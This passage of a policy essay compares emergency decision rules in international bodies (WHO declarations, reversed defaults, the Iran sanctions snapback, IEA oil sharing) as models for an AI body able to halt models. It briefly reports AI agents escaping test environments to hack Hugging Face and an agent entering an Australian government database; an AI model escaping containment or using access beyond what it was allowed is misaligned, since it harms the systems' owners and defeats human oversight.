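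The effects of a declaration are hard to measure, because the WHO declares emergencies when outbreaks are already getting worse and governments are paying attention. Some effects are direct. In May 2026 Tedros released another $3.4 million from the WHO's contingency fund. The declaration also began the countdown for the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a declaration, according to IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026). On day 192 the WHO was still calling for faster trials of candidate vaccines and treatments, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

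The two affected countries make a useful comparison because they were covered by the same declaration on the same day.

| | Uganda | DRC |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases by 11 June | 19 | 689 |
| Later course | Outbreak over on 27 August, after 20 cases | 7,890 cases by 23 September |

These figures come from *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness*. By 17 November the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Uganda had a far easier task, with mostly imported cases and no war in the affected area, while the DRC had months of undetected spread, attacks by armed groups and strikes by unpaid health workers. Kapila tried to work out how much each cause contributed but concluded that the public data did not allow it. The fastest-growing Ebola epidemic on record came after the fastest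 declaration on record, so a quick declaration is not enough without people on the ground who can respond to it.

### Advice that governments ignore

In 2014 the WHO advised against general bans on travel and trade with the countries that had Ebola. A year later, an independent panel under Barbara Stocking found that nearly a quarter of WHO member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that the WHO had not recommended. In 2020 the WHO again advised against restrictions when it declared COVID-19 an international emergency. The next day the United States announced a ban on most travellers from China. Dozens of other governments did the same.

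Under Article 43, a state may go further than the WHO recommends if it has scientific grounds and no milder measure would be enough. If its measures seriously disrupt travel or trade, it must explain them to the WHO within 48 hours. The WHO can ask the state to reconsider but cannot force it to.

Ignoring the advice is not always a mistake. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the travel ban around Wuhan cut the number of cases reaching other countries by almost 80 percent until mid-February, although it delayed the epidemic inside China by only a few days. A government that closed its border could reasonably have thought that doing so would give it more time to prepare.

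Travel bans can discourage governments from reporting outbreaks early. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. An AI laboratory that reported a dangerous capability might similarly lose customers to one that had not looked for it, so an AI body would need some way to protect those who report early.

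The lack of binding force also helps explain why members delegated the power. In the earlier compliance model, a state that dislikes a recommendation loses almost nothing by being overruled, because it need not comply. If declarations automatically closed factories or borders, members would probably have kept the decision for themselves or insisted on a veto.

### Why the United States left

The United States, the WHO's largest funder, gave notice of withdrawal in January 2025 and ceased to be a member a year later. In July 2025 it also rejected the 2024 amendments. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and secretary of state Marco Rubio said the amendments threatened American sovereignty, and their departments claimed the WHO would be able to order lockdowns and travel restrictions. This looks like a clear example of emergency powers driving away a powerful member.

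The claim about lockdowns is wrong. Recommendations were non-binding before the amendments and still are, and the text confirms that states have the sovereign right to make their own health laws. Recommendations can still influence governments, since they can include quarantine and compulsory vaccination, and a government may find it easier to impose such measures when the WHO has endorsed them. But the same list of possible recommendations was already in the 2005 text, which the United States had accepted.

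The timing is also evidence against emergency powers being the main cause of the US withdrawal. The United States gave notice of withdrawal six months before it rejected the amendments. The executive order behind the withdrawal cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its lack of independence from other governments, its failure to reform, and the size of American contributions compared with China's. The order also broke off negotiations on the amendments, but as a consequence of leaving.

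When President Trump first tried to leave the WHO in 2020, he complained that the Director-General had used the emergency power too late, nearly the opposite of overreach. In a letter that May, he accused Tedros of giving in to Chinese pressure not to declare an emergency on 22 January, which the WHO denies. He also objected to the WHO's advice against travel bans, which his government had been free to ignore and did.

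American policy also changed with the government in office. In January 2022 the Biden administration proposed amendments that would have let the WHO share information sooner and issue intermediate alerts. In June 2024 the State Department welcomed the final package as strengthening pandemic preparedness (cited in NUS Centre for International Law, 2024). In January 2026 the Trump administration ordered withdrawal from 66 other international bodies, most of which have no emergency powers. This is consistent with von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, who found no systematic link between how much authority an organisation has and whether states withdraw from it.

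Emergency powers probably mattered more in Argentina, which announced its own withdrawal in February 2025. President Milei's government blamed the WHO for supporting long lockdowns and said it would not let an international body interfere in the country's health policy. Italy rejected the amendments but stayed in the organisation.

The evidence therefore suggests that emergency powers were a minor cause of the American exit and a larger cause of the rejection. This is only partly reassuring for an AI body. Two governments campaigned against powers the WHO does not have, so a director who could halt a company's product should expect much stronger resistance.

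### Powers that stay and powers that shrink

International bodies sometimes take powers in a crisis that their rules do not clearly give them. In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen argues that these powers later either become a normal part of the organisation or are cut back, depending on who wins a public argument about proportionality. Defenders have to show that the measures were suited to the danger, that milder ones would have failed, and that the benefits justified the intrusion. If they succeed, opponents find it hard to keep resisting without seeming unreasonable; otherwise, the organisation has to accept limits.

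During the SARS epidemic of 2003, the International Health Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The WHO Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, nevertheless issued a global alert, publicly criticised China for withholding information, and advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong, Toronto and other places. Canada protested, but the epidemic ended within months, after about 8,100 cases, and most governments credited the WHO. In 2005 governments revised the Regulations to authorise much of what Brundtland had done without clear authority, including using unofficial reports and declaring emergencies.

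Chan declared the 2009 influenza outbreak an emergency in April and a pandemic in June, which activated contracts that obliged several governments to buy vaccines. The disease was milder than they had feared, leaving them with millions of unused doses. The WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee members secret, and journalists reported that some of its influenza advisers had ties to drug companies. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the WHO of wasting public money. The WHO afterwards began publishing members' names and interests, and in 2013 it stopped linking national measures to its global pandemic phases.

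The theory explains these two cases well, but governments judged proportionality after they knew how each outbreak had ended, which Brundtland and Chan could not know when they acted. Even with hindsight, the verdict on 2009 was shaky, because critics relied on about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths, whereas Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the virus had killed roughly 285,000 people in its first year. A simpler possible explanation is that powerful states supported the WHO's new powers in 2005 because they wanted early warning of diseases from abroad, and turned against the WHO in 2010 because they had paid for the vaccines.

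A backlash against one false alarm can also delay the next alarm. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* links the WHO's hesitation over Ebola in 2014 to the criticism it had received over H1N1. Budget cuts had also shrunk the WHO's outbreak staff by then, so the criticism cannot explain all of the hesitation. Still, a director who has been ridiculed for a false alarm has a personal reason to wait for more evidence before raising another.

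If Kreuder-Sonnen is right, declaring an emergency before consulting the committee will probably become normal practice, because the 2026 epidemic proved as serious as Tedros had feared. Emergency powers may also become permanent without much public argument. The polio emergency has lasted for over a decade and drawn little, perhaps because its recommendations affect only a few countries.

### Holding the Director-General to account

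*Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* (2016), by the legal scholar J. Benton Heath, treats the WHO's declarations as an exercise of public power because they influence money, travel and countries' reputations, even though they are not binding. Heath argues that the law should hold the WHO accountable for this power by requiring it to justify its decisions openly and allowing others to contest and review them. The experience of 2014 also showed that officials need to be accountable for failing to act as well as for going too far.

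The amended Regulations guard against overreach much better than against inaction. After a declaration, the Director-General must publish the committee's membership and views and the evidence for the recommendations. The affected state can ask for an end to the emergency and make its case to the committee, and it can take a dispute with the WHO to the Health Assembly. But a neighbouring state that fears an outbreak has no right to a committee meeting, and the Director-General does not have to give reasons for not convening one. A duty to give reasons might have made the discussion in the June 2014 emails public two months before the declaration.

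An AI body could close this gap easily. Any member, or a fixed number of the body's own experts, could be entitled to request a declaration, and the director would have 48 hours to make one or publish the reasons for refusing. The director would still decide alone, without a vote, but would find it much harder to delay quietly.

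## Reversed defaults, deadlines and expiry clauses

A WHO Director-General can delay an alarm by doing nothing, and a council can delay a measure by not voting on it. Under a reversed default, a triggered measure goes ahead if nobody acts to stop it. Reversing the default can change the outcome more than a large change in the threshold.

### Three quarters to start or three quarters to stop

Suppose nine members of a 20-member council favour a 30-day halt on an AI model, seven oppose it, and four abstain because they have no instructions from their governments. If three quarters of all members must vote for the halt, it needs 15 votes and fails with nine. It would also fail if the threshold were two thirds (14 votes) or a simple majority (11). But if the halt takes effect unless three quarters of all members vote against it, it goes ahead, because its opponents have only seven of the 15 votes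 they need.

The four abstentions count against the halt under the ordinary rule and for it under the reversed one. This difference matters in an emergency, when many governments are still undecided.

The next table assumes that all 20 members vote and that each favours the halt with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Rule | Chance of a halt if that probability is 0.6 | Chance of a halt if it is 0.3 |
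|---|---|---|
| 15 votes to start | 13% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 11 votes to start | 76% | 2% |
| 15 votes to stop | Over 99% | 58% |

The right-hand column shows the drawback. Under the reversed default, a halt that most members dislike would still go ahead more often than not.

Because repeal takes a three-quarters majority, six members can keep a halt in force by refusing to vote against it. This makes the rule similar to a very low threshold, except that an ordinary threshold below half would let a different minority repeal the measure the next day. If the rule covered every proposal, two groups of six could put contradictory orders into force, so the treaty has to list in advance the measures the rule covers.

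The effect of a reversed default also depends heavily on how many objections can stop a measure. In a silence procedure, one objection is enough, so it works much like consensus even though the text passes by default.

### Two ways to start an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote against it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The requesting and inspected states do not vote, and the Council's discussions may not delay the inspectors, who can arrive 12 hours after the inspected state learns of the request. Once they arrive,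 the inspected state may negotiate over access to the site for up to 108 hours.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which governments completed four years later, uses the ordinary default, under which an inspection goes ahead only if the Executive Council approves it. Approval requires 30 votes in favour from the 51 members within 96 hours, according to the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996). Abstaining has the same effect as voting no, so 22 members can block a request. China had wanted a two-thirds majority, and 30 was a compromise with the United States.

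If both councils split in the same proportions as the 20-member council above, a nuclear inspection would fail with about 23 votes for it, while a chemical inspection would go ahead with about 14 votes against it.

The test-ban treaty reverses its default once inspectors are at work. They must report within 25 days of the Council approving the inspection, and they may then continue unless 26 Council members vote within 72 hours to stop them. The inspection ends after 60 days unless 26 members vote to extend it by up to 70 days. A state that makes an abusive request may have to pay for the preparations, and it can temporarily lose its right to request inspections or sit on the Council.

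Neither rule has been used. No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and no state can request an inspection under the nuclear test-ban treaty because it is not in force.

The reversed default keeps the Council from delaying a challenge inspection, but a government still has to request one, and governments probably find that too risky. If an inspection found nothing, it would embarrass the state that requested it and help to clear the accused state, which could then make a request of its own. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked international experts to confirm which chemical the attackers had used, but did not request an inspection in Russia, which it blamed. Supporters of challenge inspections can argue that requests are unnecessary because the threat of an inspection is enough to deter cheating,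 but it did not deter Syria, which used chemical weapons after joining the convention.

### Turning the veto around

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Western governments wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed that. The negotiators solved this with the "snapback" in Security Council Resolution 2231, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

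Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a veto, which normally preserves the existing situation, could bring the sanctions back. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to shield Iran from this.

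They voted for the arrangement anyway. It was narrow, since it could restore only six earlier resolutions, all of which both countries had supported, and it would lapse after ten years. Contracts signed with Iran before the sanctions returned were exempt if they complied with the deal. The resolution also included a reversed default that favoured Iran. If a joint commission of the deal's parties recommended a sale of nuclear equipment, the sale could go ahead unless the Council rejected it within five working days, and any permanent member could veto the rejection.

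The United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members did not accept that it still had that right, and almost no government applied the sanctions. Even an automatic measure depends on members agreeing that someone has validly triggered it.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. By then Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than 40 times the agreed limit, according to *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), a briefing from Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council. On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with 4 votes for, 9 against and 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council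 Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same vote on 26 September. The sanctions returned the next evening, New York time.

The same preferences would have produced the opposite result under the Council's ordinary rule. The nine members who voted against relief were just enough to impose sanctions, but Russia or China would have vetoed the sanctions, and lowering the Council's threshold from nine votes to eight would not have prevented that.

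The procedure took 30 days, whereas the first UN sanctions came 322 days after the IAEA Board referred Iran in 2006. But Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, and the three governments waited about six years before starting the procedure.

### Why Russia and China reject the result

Two weeks before the trigger, Russia argued that a complaint had to go through a joint commission, and then ministers or an advisory board, before it could reach the Council (Polyanskiy, 2025, *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*). It added that the Europeans had lost the right to complain by keeping sanctions they had promised to lift in October 2023, and that Iran had only been responding to the American withdrawal. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification by a state in the deal.

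The resolution's wording favours Britain on procedure, since it only "encourages" the parties to use the deal's dispute process. Polyanskiy says the parties would first have had to fix gaps in this process by consensus. If so, Iran or Russia could have blocked the trigger, which would have made reversing the default pointless. The objection about the Europeans' conduct is harder to dismiss, because the resolution does not specify whether a state that has broken its side of the deal may still use the snapback.

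According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025), Russia's delegate told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia and China hold that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions ended with it.

### Sanctions without monitors

The sanctions returned without a vote, but the Council still had to agree on a chair for the sanctions committee and a panel of experts to monitor compliance. In April 2026 China and Russia rejected the candidates for the panel, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The dispute spread to other subjects, and by August the Council had not agreed on that year's committee chairs, the longest such delay in its history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council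 in record eight month deadlock* (2026).

On 17 September, 11 members supported extending the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the extension, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The mandate expired nine days later, before the panel had started work.

Some governments do apply the sanctions. Security Council Report (2026) says the committee had received nine requests to exempt assets from the freeze, which would be unnecessary if the sanctions were being ignored. Each time, China and Russia wrote that they did not consider themselves bound. The United States accuses Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026 in breach of the embargo, according to VOA (2026), the American government's broadcaster.

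The WTO's founders ended the losing side's power to block a ruling by making rulings binding unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. But appointing appeal judges still took consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and since December 2019 there have been too few judges to hear an appeal. A country that loses a case can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. If an AI body could order a halt by reversed default but needed a vote to appoint its testers, opponents of a halt could prevent it by blocking those appointments.

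### The oil-sharing plan

Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after Arab producers cut production and embargoed several of them. Each member had to hold enough oil to last at least 60 days without imports, according to the agreement's text in the United Nations treaty collection. If the group lost 7 percent of its normal supply, members would cut consumption by 7 percent and share the remaining oil.

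IEA staff decide whether the loss has reached 7 percent. A committee of members then has 48 hours to meet and check the figures and another 48 to report. The Governing Board, on which every member sits, has 48 hours to meet and 48 to decide. The plan goes ahead unless a special majority, well above half of the votes, stops or changes it. The procedure takes about eight days, and members then have 15 days to carry out the plan. According to the IEA, the Board's decisions are binding on all members.

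The agency has never activated the plan. During the 1979 shortage that followed the Iranian revolution, the group's overall loss stayed below 7 percent. The agreement also covered a single country with a larger loss, and Sweden asked for help on that basis but did not get it. In 1984 members adopted a more flexible alternative under which they consult early in a crisis and agree to release oil from their reserves. They did this in 1991, 2005, 2011, twice in 2022, and in 2026.

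IEA members agreed to their latest and largest oil release after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and traffic through the Strait of Hormuz nearly stopped. On 11 March, all 32 members backed a release of 400 million barrels, according to Hernandez and Lawler's *IEA members agree to record strategic oil reserve release to tame prices* (2026). Members had released 183 million barrels in 2022, according to Bloomberg's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026).

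The 2026 decision took 11 days and was unanimous, so the automatic plan would have saved little time, if any. Agreement was easy because high prices hurt nearly all members and each could choose its own contribution. The United States offered 172 million barrels and Britain 13.5 million, according to Enerdata's *IEA member countries agree to release 400 mbl from oil stocks* (2026). The 1974 plan would have required some members to give up oil to others during a shortage. It was a response to the 1973 embargo, but in today's oil market a shortage anywhere raises prices everywhere, so releasing reserves can help all buyers at once. A fixed list of emergency measures for AI could become outdated much faster than the 1974 plan did.

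### A threshold that falls after 60 days

Intelsat, the satellite organisation, lowered its voting threshold after a deadline. Under its interim agreement of 1964, the United States started with 61 percent of the votes, Western Europe with 30.5 percent, and Canada, Australia and Japan with 8.5 percent together. Forethought reports that decisions on important matters required 12.5 percent of the votes beyond the American share, so at least one European country had to agree. After 60 days the requirement fell to 8.5 percent, and the United States could proceed without European support if Canada, Australia and Japan all agreed.

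European governments could therefore delay a decision for two months but not block it, and they could demand no more for their consent than avoiding that delay was worth to the others. The United States kept a veto throughout, so the rule would not help an AI body act against the leading state. Forethought adds that the Americans could have built the system alone but gave up some control for the good publicity of an international organisation. A permanent agreement replaced this temporary arrangement in 1973 and set a two-thirds threshold for substantive decisions.

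Sixty days is too long for a danger that doubles weekly, so an AI body would need a much shorter period. It could require three quarters of the votes for the first two days and a simple majority after that. States that wanted more information would have two days to get it, and a large minority could not use the higher threshold to block action indefinitely.

### Expiry clauses

Under a reversed default, a minority can start a measure, and an expiry clause stops that minority from keeping it in force on its own. Suppose the 20-member council's halt begins unless 15 members object, and ends after 30 days unless 11 vote to renew it. Its nine supporters then have 30 days to persuade two more members. If fewer than two find the evidence persuasive, the halt lapses without anyone having to vote against it.

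Maggi and Morelli's compliance condition gives a rough measure of the benefit. In the earlier five-member example, members obeyed majority decisions if their discount factor $\delta$ was at least 0.81. If measures went ahead unless four of the five members voted to stop them, some measures with only two supporters would pass, and these would do the group more harm than good. Members would then need a $\delta$ of at least 0.85 to keep complying. If the measures with only two supporters expired after a tenth of the usual time, 0.82 would be enough. These figures leave out the value of acting sooner, which is the reason for reversing the default.

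The Security Council learned from its sanctions on Iraq that end dates are valuable. It imposed them in August 1990 without an end date, and the United States and Britain could veto any resolution to lift them. The sanctions lasted until 2003, despite growing opposition within the Council because of the harm they did to civilians. In 2000 the Council began setting time limits on some new sanctions, such as a 12-month limit on its arms embargo against Ethiopia and Eritrea.

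The restored sanctions on Iran have the same defect as the old ones on Iraq. Polyanskiy complains that Resolution 2231 provides no way to lift them. He is wrong that open-ended sanctions are new to the UN, but he has a point about the design, because one state could bring the sanctions back, while lifting them takes nine votes and the consent of France, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Expiry clauses can also give opponents a veto over renewal. In March 2024 a Russian veto ended the mandate of the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea, though the sanctions had no end date and remain in force. The veto of September 2026 did the same to the Iran panel. An AI body would do better to put end dates on its restrictions and keep its monitoring in place until members vote to end it. Monitoring burdens members much less than a halt does, and they need its results to decide whether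 to renew the restrictions.

The target of a temporary measure may wait for it to expire. A developer under a 30-day halt could publish its model's weights on day 31. Members could prevent this by keeping the halt in place after 30 days until the model passes a safety test. But the developer's home government would then want a guarantee that the testers could not drag out their work.

An end date on a power can also push its holders to use it. The snapback was due to lapse on 18 October 2025, so the three European governments had to give notice by about 18 September or lose it. They offered to extend the deal if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not take up the offer, and the three governments triggered the snapback before it lapsed. The deadline ended years of hesitation but left little time for an agreement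 that might have made sanctions unnecessary.

### What members accept, and what they use

| Measure | Who can start it | What stops it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Any member state | Three quarters of the Executive Council, within 12 hours | No requests since 1997 |
| Snapback of UN sanctions | Any state in the Iran deal | A Security Council resolution, within 30 days | Rejected in 2020; took effect in 2025, but Russia and China do not recognise it |
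| IEA oil sharing | The agency's staff, after finding a 7 percent loss | A special majority of the Governing Board | Never activated |
| WTO dispute ruling | The country that brings the complaint | Consensus of all members | Routine from 1995 to 2019 |

Each of these measures is narrow, and members agreed on its content before any crisis. None of the treaties lets a minority order whatever it thinks an emergency requires. Governments apparently accept a reversed default only when they can work out its worst consequences for them.

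They have also been reluctant to use it, except at the WTO. A country that complains there wants something for its own exporters, and most large traders expect to bring some cases and defend others, so a complaint does little damage to relations. A state that requests a challenge inspection publicly accuses another of a grave crime, and gains little more from the inspection than every other member does. Four cases cannot prove this explanation, but it fits Maggi and Morelli's finding that members comply more readily when a body decides often and the stakes are low.

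An AI body might therefore start with a small measure it would use regularly, such as an extra week of testing whenever a model reached an agreed score on a hacking test. Members would get used to complying and would no longer take a request as an accusation. A government that had accepted ten such delays would still find it much harder to accept an open-ended halt on its leading company's best model.

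## How existing and proposed AI bodies would decide

No worldwide AI body can order extra testing of an AI model. The UN has a scientific panel and a forum for talks, and the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The Security Council could issue binding orders, but the United States and China, which host most of the leading developers, can each veto them.

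| Body or arrangement | What it can do | Can it bind anyone? | Can it halt a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess the evidence and publish reports | No | No |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Bring governments together to talk | No | No |
| UN General Assembly | Recommend | No | No |
| UN Security Council | Give orders to states | Yes, with nine votes and no veto | Only by ordering states to do it |
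| US–China incident channel | Pass on warnings | No | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as China proposed it | Promote joint development and common standards | No | No |
| European Commission | Enforce the EU's AI Act | Yes, companies that sell in the EU | Yes, but only in the EU |

The Commission is the only body in the table that can act directly against a developer. It can require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. These powers took effect in August 2026, and the Commission can use them without a vote by the member states. But an American company could keep selling the model outside the EU, and Europeans could still download open weights published abroad.

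China proposed its World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and offered to host it in Shanghai. China kept a veto in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and the new organization's voting rule will show how much control China is willing to share.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created both UN bodies in August 2025, through a resolution described in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel's 40 members assess existing research and publish an annual report, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The panel can also publish between annual reports. In September 2026 it described how AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where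 developers share models.

Two months is fast for the UN, but an emergency body would need an assessment within days. The panel also relies on tests run by others, so an error that misled the laboratories would probably mislead all 40 experts too.

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. Tony Oweke, who helped secure both bodies as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told him that the first chance to give them more power is a review in 2027 or 2028. Nighat Dad, a digital rights advocate who has advised the UN on AI, told him that only a few companies and their home governments can slow AI development.

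The United States opposed even the panel, voting with Paraguay against the appointment of its members in February 2026. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, according to Newsday. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate". The panel still started work, because it needed only experts and published research. Majority voting works well for tasks like this, which don't require the outvoted state's help.

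### One briefing in the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened a ministerial meeting on the most advanced AI models. It was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

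The meeting was a briefing, where members make statements but do not vote. France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, so the subject falls within the Council's remit. This matters legally because the Council must find a threat to peace before it can use its strongest powers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

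If its permanent members agreed, the Security Council could move faster than any new body is likely to. It imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait in 1990. It can also reach private companies through their governments. In 2004 it required every state to outlaw attempts by private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require every state to stop the publication of weights for models above an agreed level of danger. The Council has the legal power to do this but not the consent of the states that hold vetoes, above all the United States and China.

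### A hotline with no agreed alarm

Two days after Kratsios spoke, the US government announced an agreement on AI with China. President Trump and President Xi had reached it during Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House said the two countries would "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, its name for all AI. The Chinese text has "AI incidents" but is otherwise almost the same. The two countries also set up a regular dialogue, with the next exchange planned for November. They agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

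Neither text defines an incident. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that on 11 November US Treasury Secretary Bessent said he hoped to use that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to build a channel with China for reporting risks and to compare methods of testing models. He wanted each country to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

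Each government decides alone whether to send a warning, so a message could arrive within minutes without negotiation, but a government can also keep quiet. A state that finds an unusual disease outbreak has four questions to answer and 24 hours to report, whereas the published terms on AI contain no such test. The two governments could agree on a short list of events that either must report, such as the theft of a leading model's weights or an agent operating outside its developer's control, so that keeping quiet about one would breach the agreement.

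The channel also leaves out all other countries. It gives Australia, for example, no right to a warning about an American agent in an Australian database. It also doesn't cover the release of AI systems. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) suggests that the talks next address what developers must do before they release a system.

### A year to agree on a framework

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. He wanted it to include independent oversight, credible ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*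 (2026) adds that he wanted the framework to include the whole world.

The Secretary-General can bring a danger to the Security Council's attention but cannot make states negotiate. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline. The main request in the summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. For many of these governments, access to AI is as urgent as its dangers, and they might accept limits more readily in a package that included computing power. The Montreal Protocol's fund made China and India more willing to accept that treaty's limits.

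A year looks short next to the 542 days that WHO members had spent on a single annex by mid-November, but a narrower agreement could be much quicker. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days. Five months later, states adopted a convention requiring governments to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them, and it entered into force the next month. The convention covered only the sharing of information, and it followed a disaster that had caused widespread fear. A duty to report AI incidents might be possible on Guterres's timetable even if a power to halt models is not.

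### 79 votes to 57

Two days after the Barbados summit, the UN published the result of its divided vote on a Russian draft about AI governance. The press release, *Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade*, gives the count as 79 for, 57 against and 47 abstaining, according to EconoTimes. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026) gives 42 abstentions, but the difference does not affect the result because abstentions don't count. Kommersant published its story before midnight in New York on 24 November, so the vote probably took place that day.

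The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on civilian uses of AI, support the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and call for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. The full General Assembly is due to consider it in December.

Very little in that summary explains 57 votes against, and much of the opposition was about procedure.

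| Delegation | Position | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | For | The draft duplicates no existing process; AI should serve all countries, without a few states and corporations dictating terms |
| Cuba | For | Developing countries need a real part in making AI and its rules |
| Mexico | For | Supported the text, but wanted respect for the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | No secured money to help poorer countries take part in the next Dialogue |
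| United States | Objected | The draft favours particular technologies and approaches |
| European Union | Objected | It departs from an earlier commitment and tries to steer a separate UN process before talks on substance |
| Canada, with Australia and New Zealand | Objected | Mainly procedural concerns |

Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted no. Most of these governments had supported the scientific panel in February, so they were objecting to this text, and probably to its sponsor, rather than to a UN role in AI. Russia may not have tried hard to win them over, because the text needed only a simple majority of those voting.

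The draft would have failed under other decision rules. It fell short of two thirds, and it would not have met a Montreal-style requirement for a separate majority of developed countries. It would also have failed under the IMF's voting weights, since the EU's members, the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada together hold more than half of the votes there.

The vote is a weak test of whether majority voting drives states away. The resolution is only a recommendation, so being outvoted had no consequences for the United States, which had opposed UN governance of AI long before the vote. The vote does show that a resolution on AI can win a majority without the United States or the EU, and that such a majority does not change what American laboratories do. If the 79 states had ordered a 90-day halt on an American model, the United States would have had the same objections and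 also a strong commercial reason to ignore the order.

The draft may also hurt the two bodies it supports. They had broad backing in February, but by November they were named in a text that split the committee. A recorded vote was not unusual, since the committee held one on 12 of its 13 texts that day, but a body that needs trust from both sides gains little from winning a divided vote.

### Two governments and a Director-General

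*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects AI much smarter than humans to cause human extinction. The treaty starts with the states that could stop the development of such AI, and puts an Executive Council of two members, the United States and China, in charge. The Council can admit others later. Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join the agreement but only a few to control changes to it, so that it stays flexible.

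The main limits apply to training, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a computer performs to produce a model.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited |
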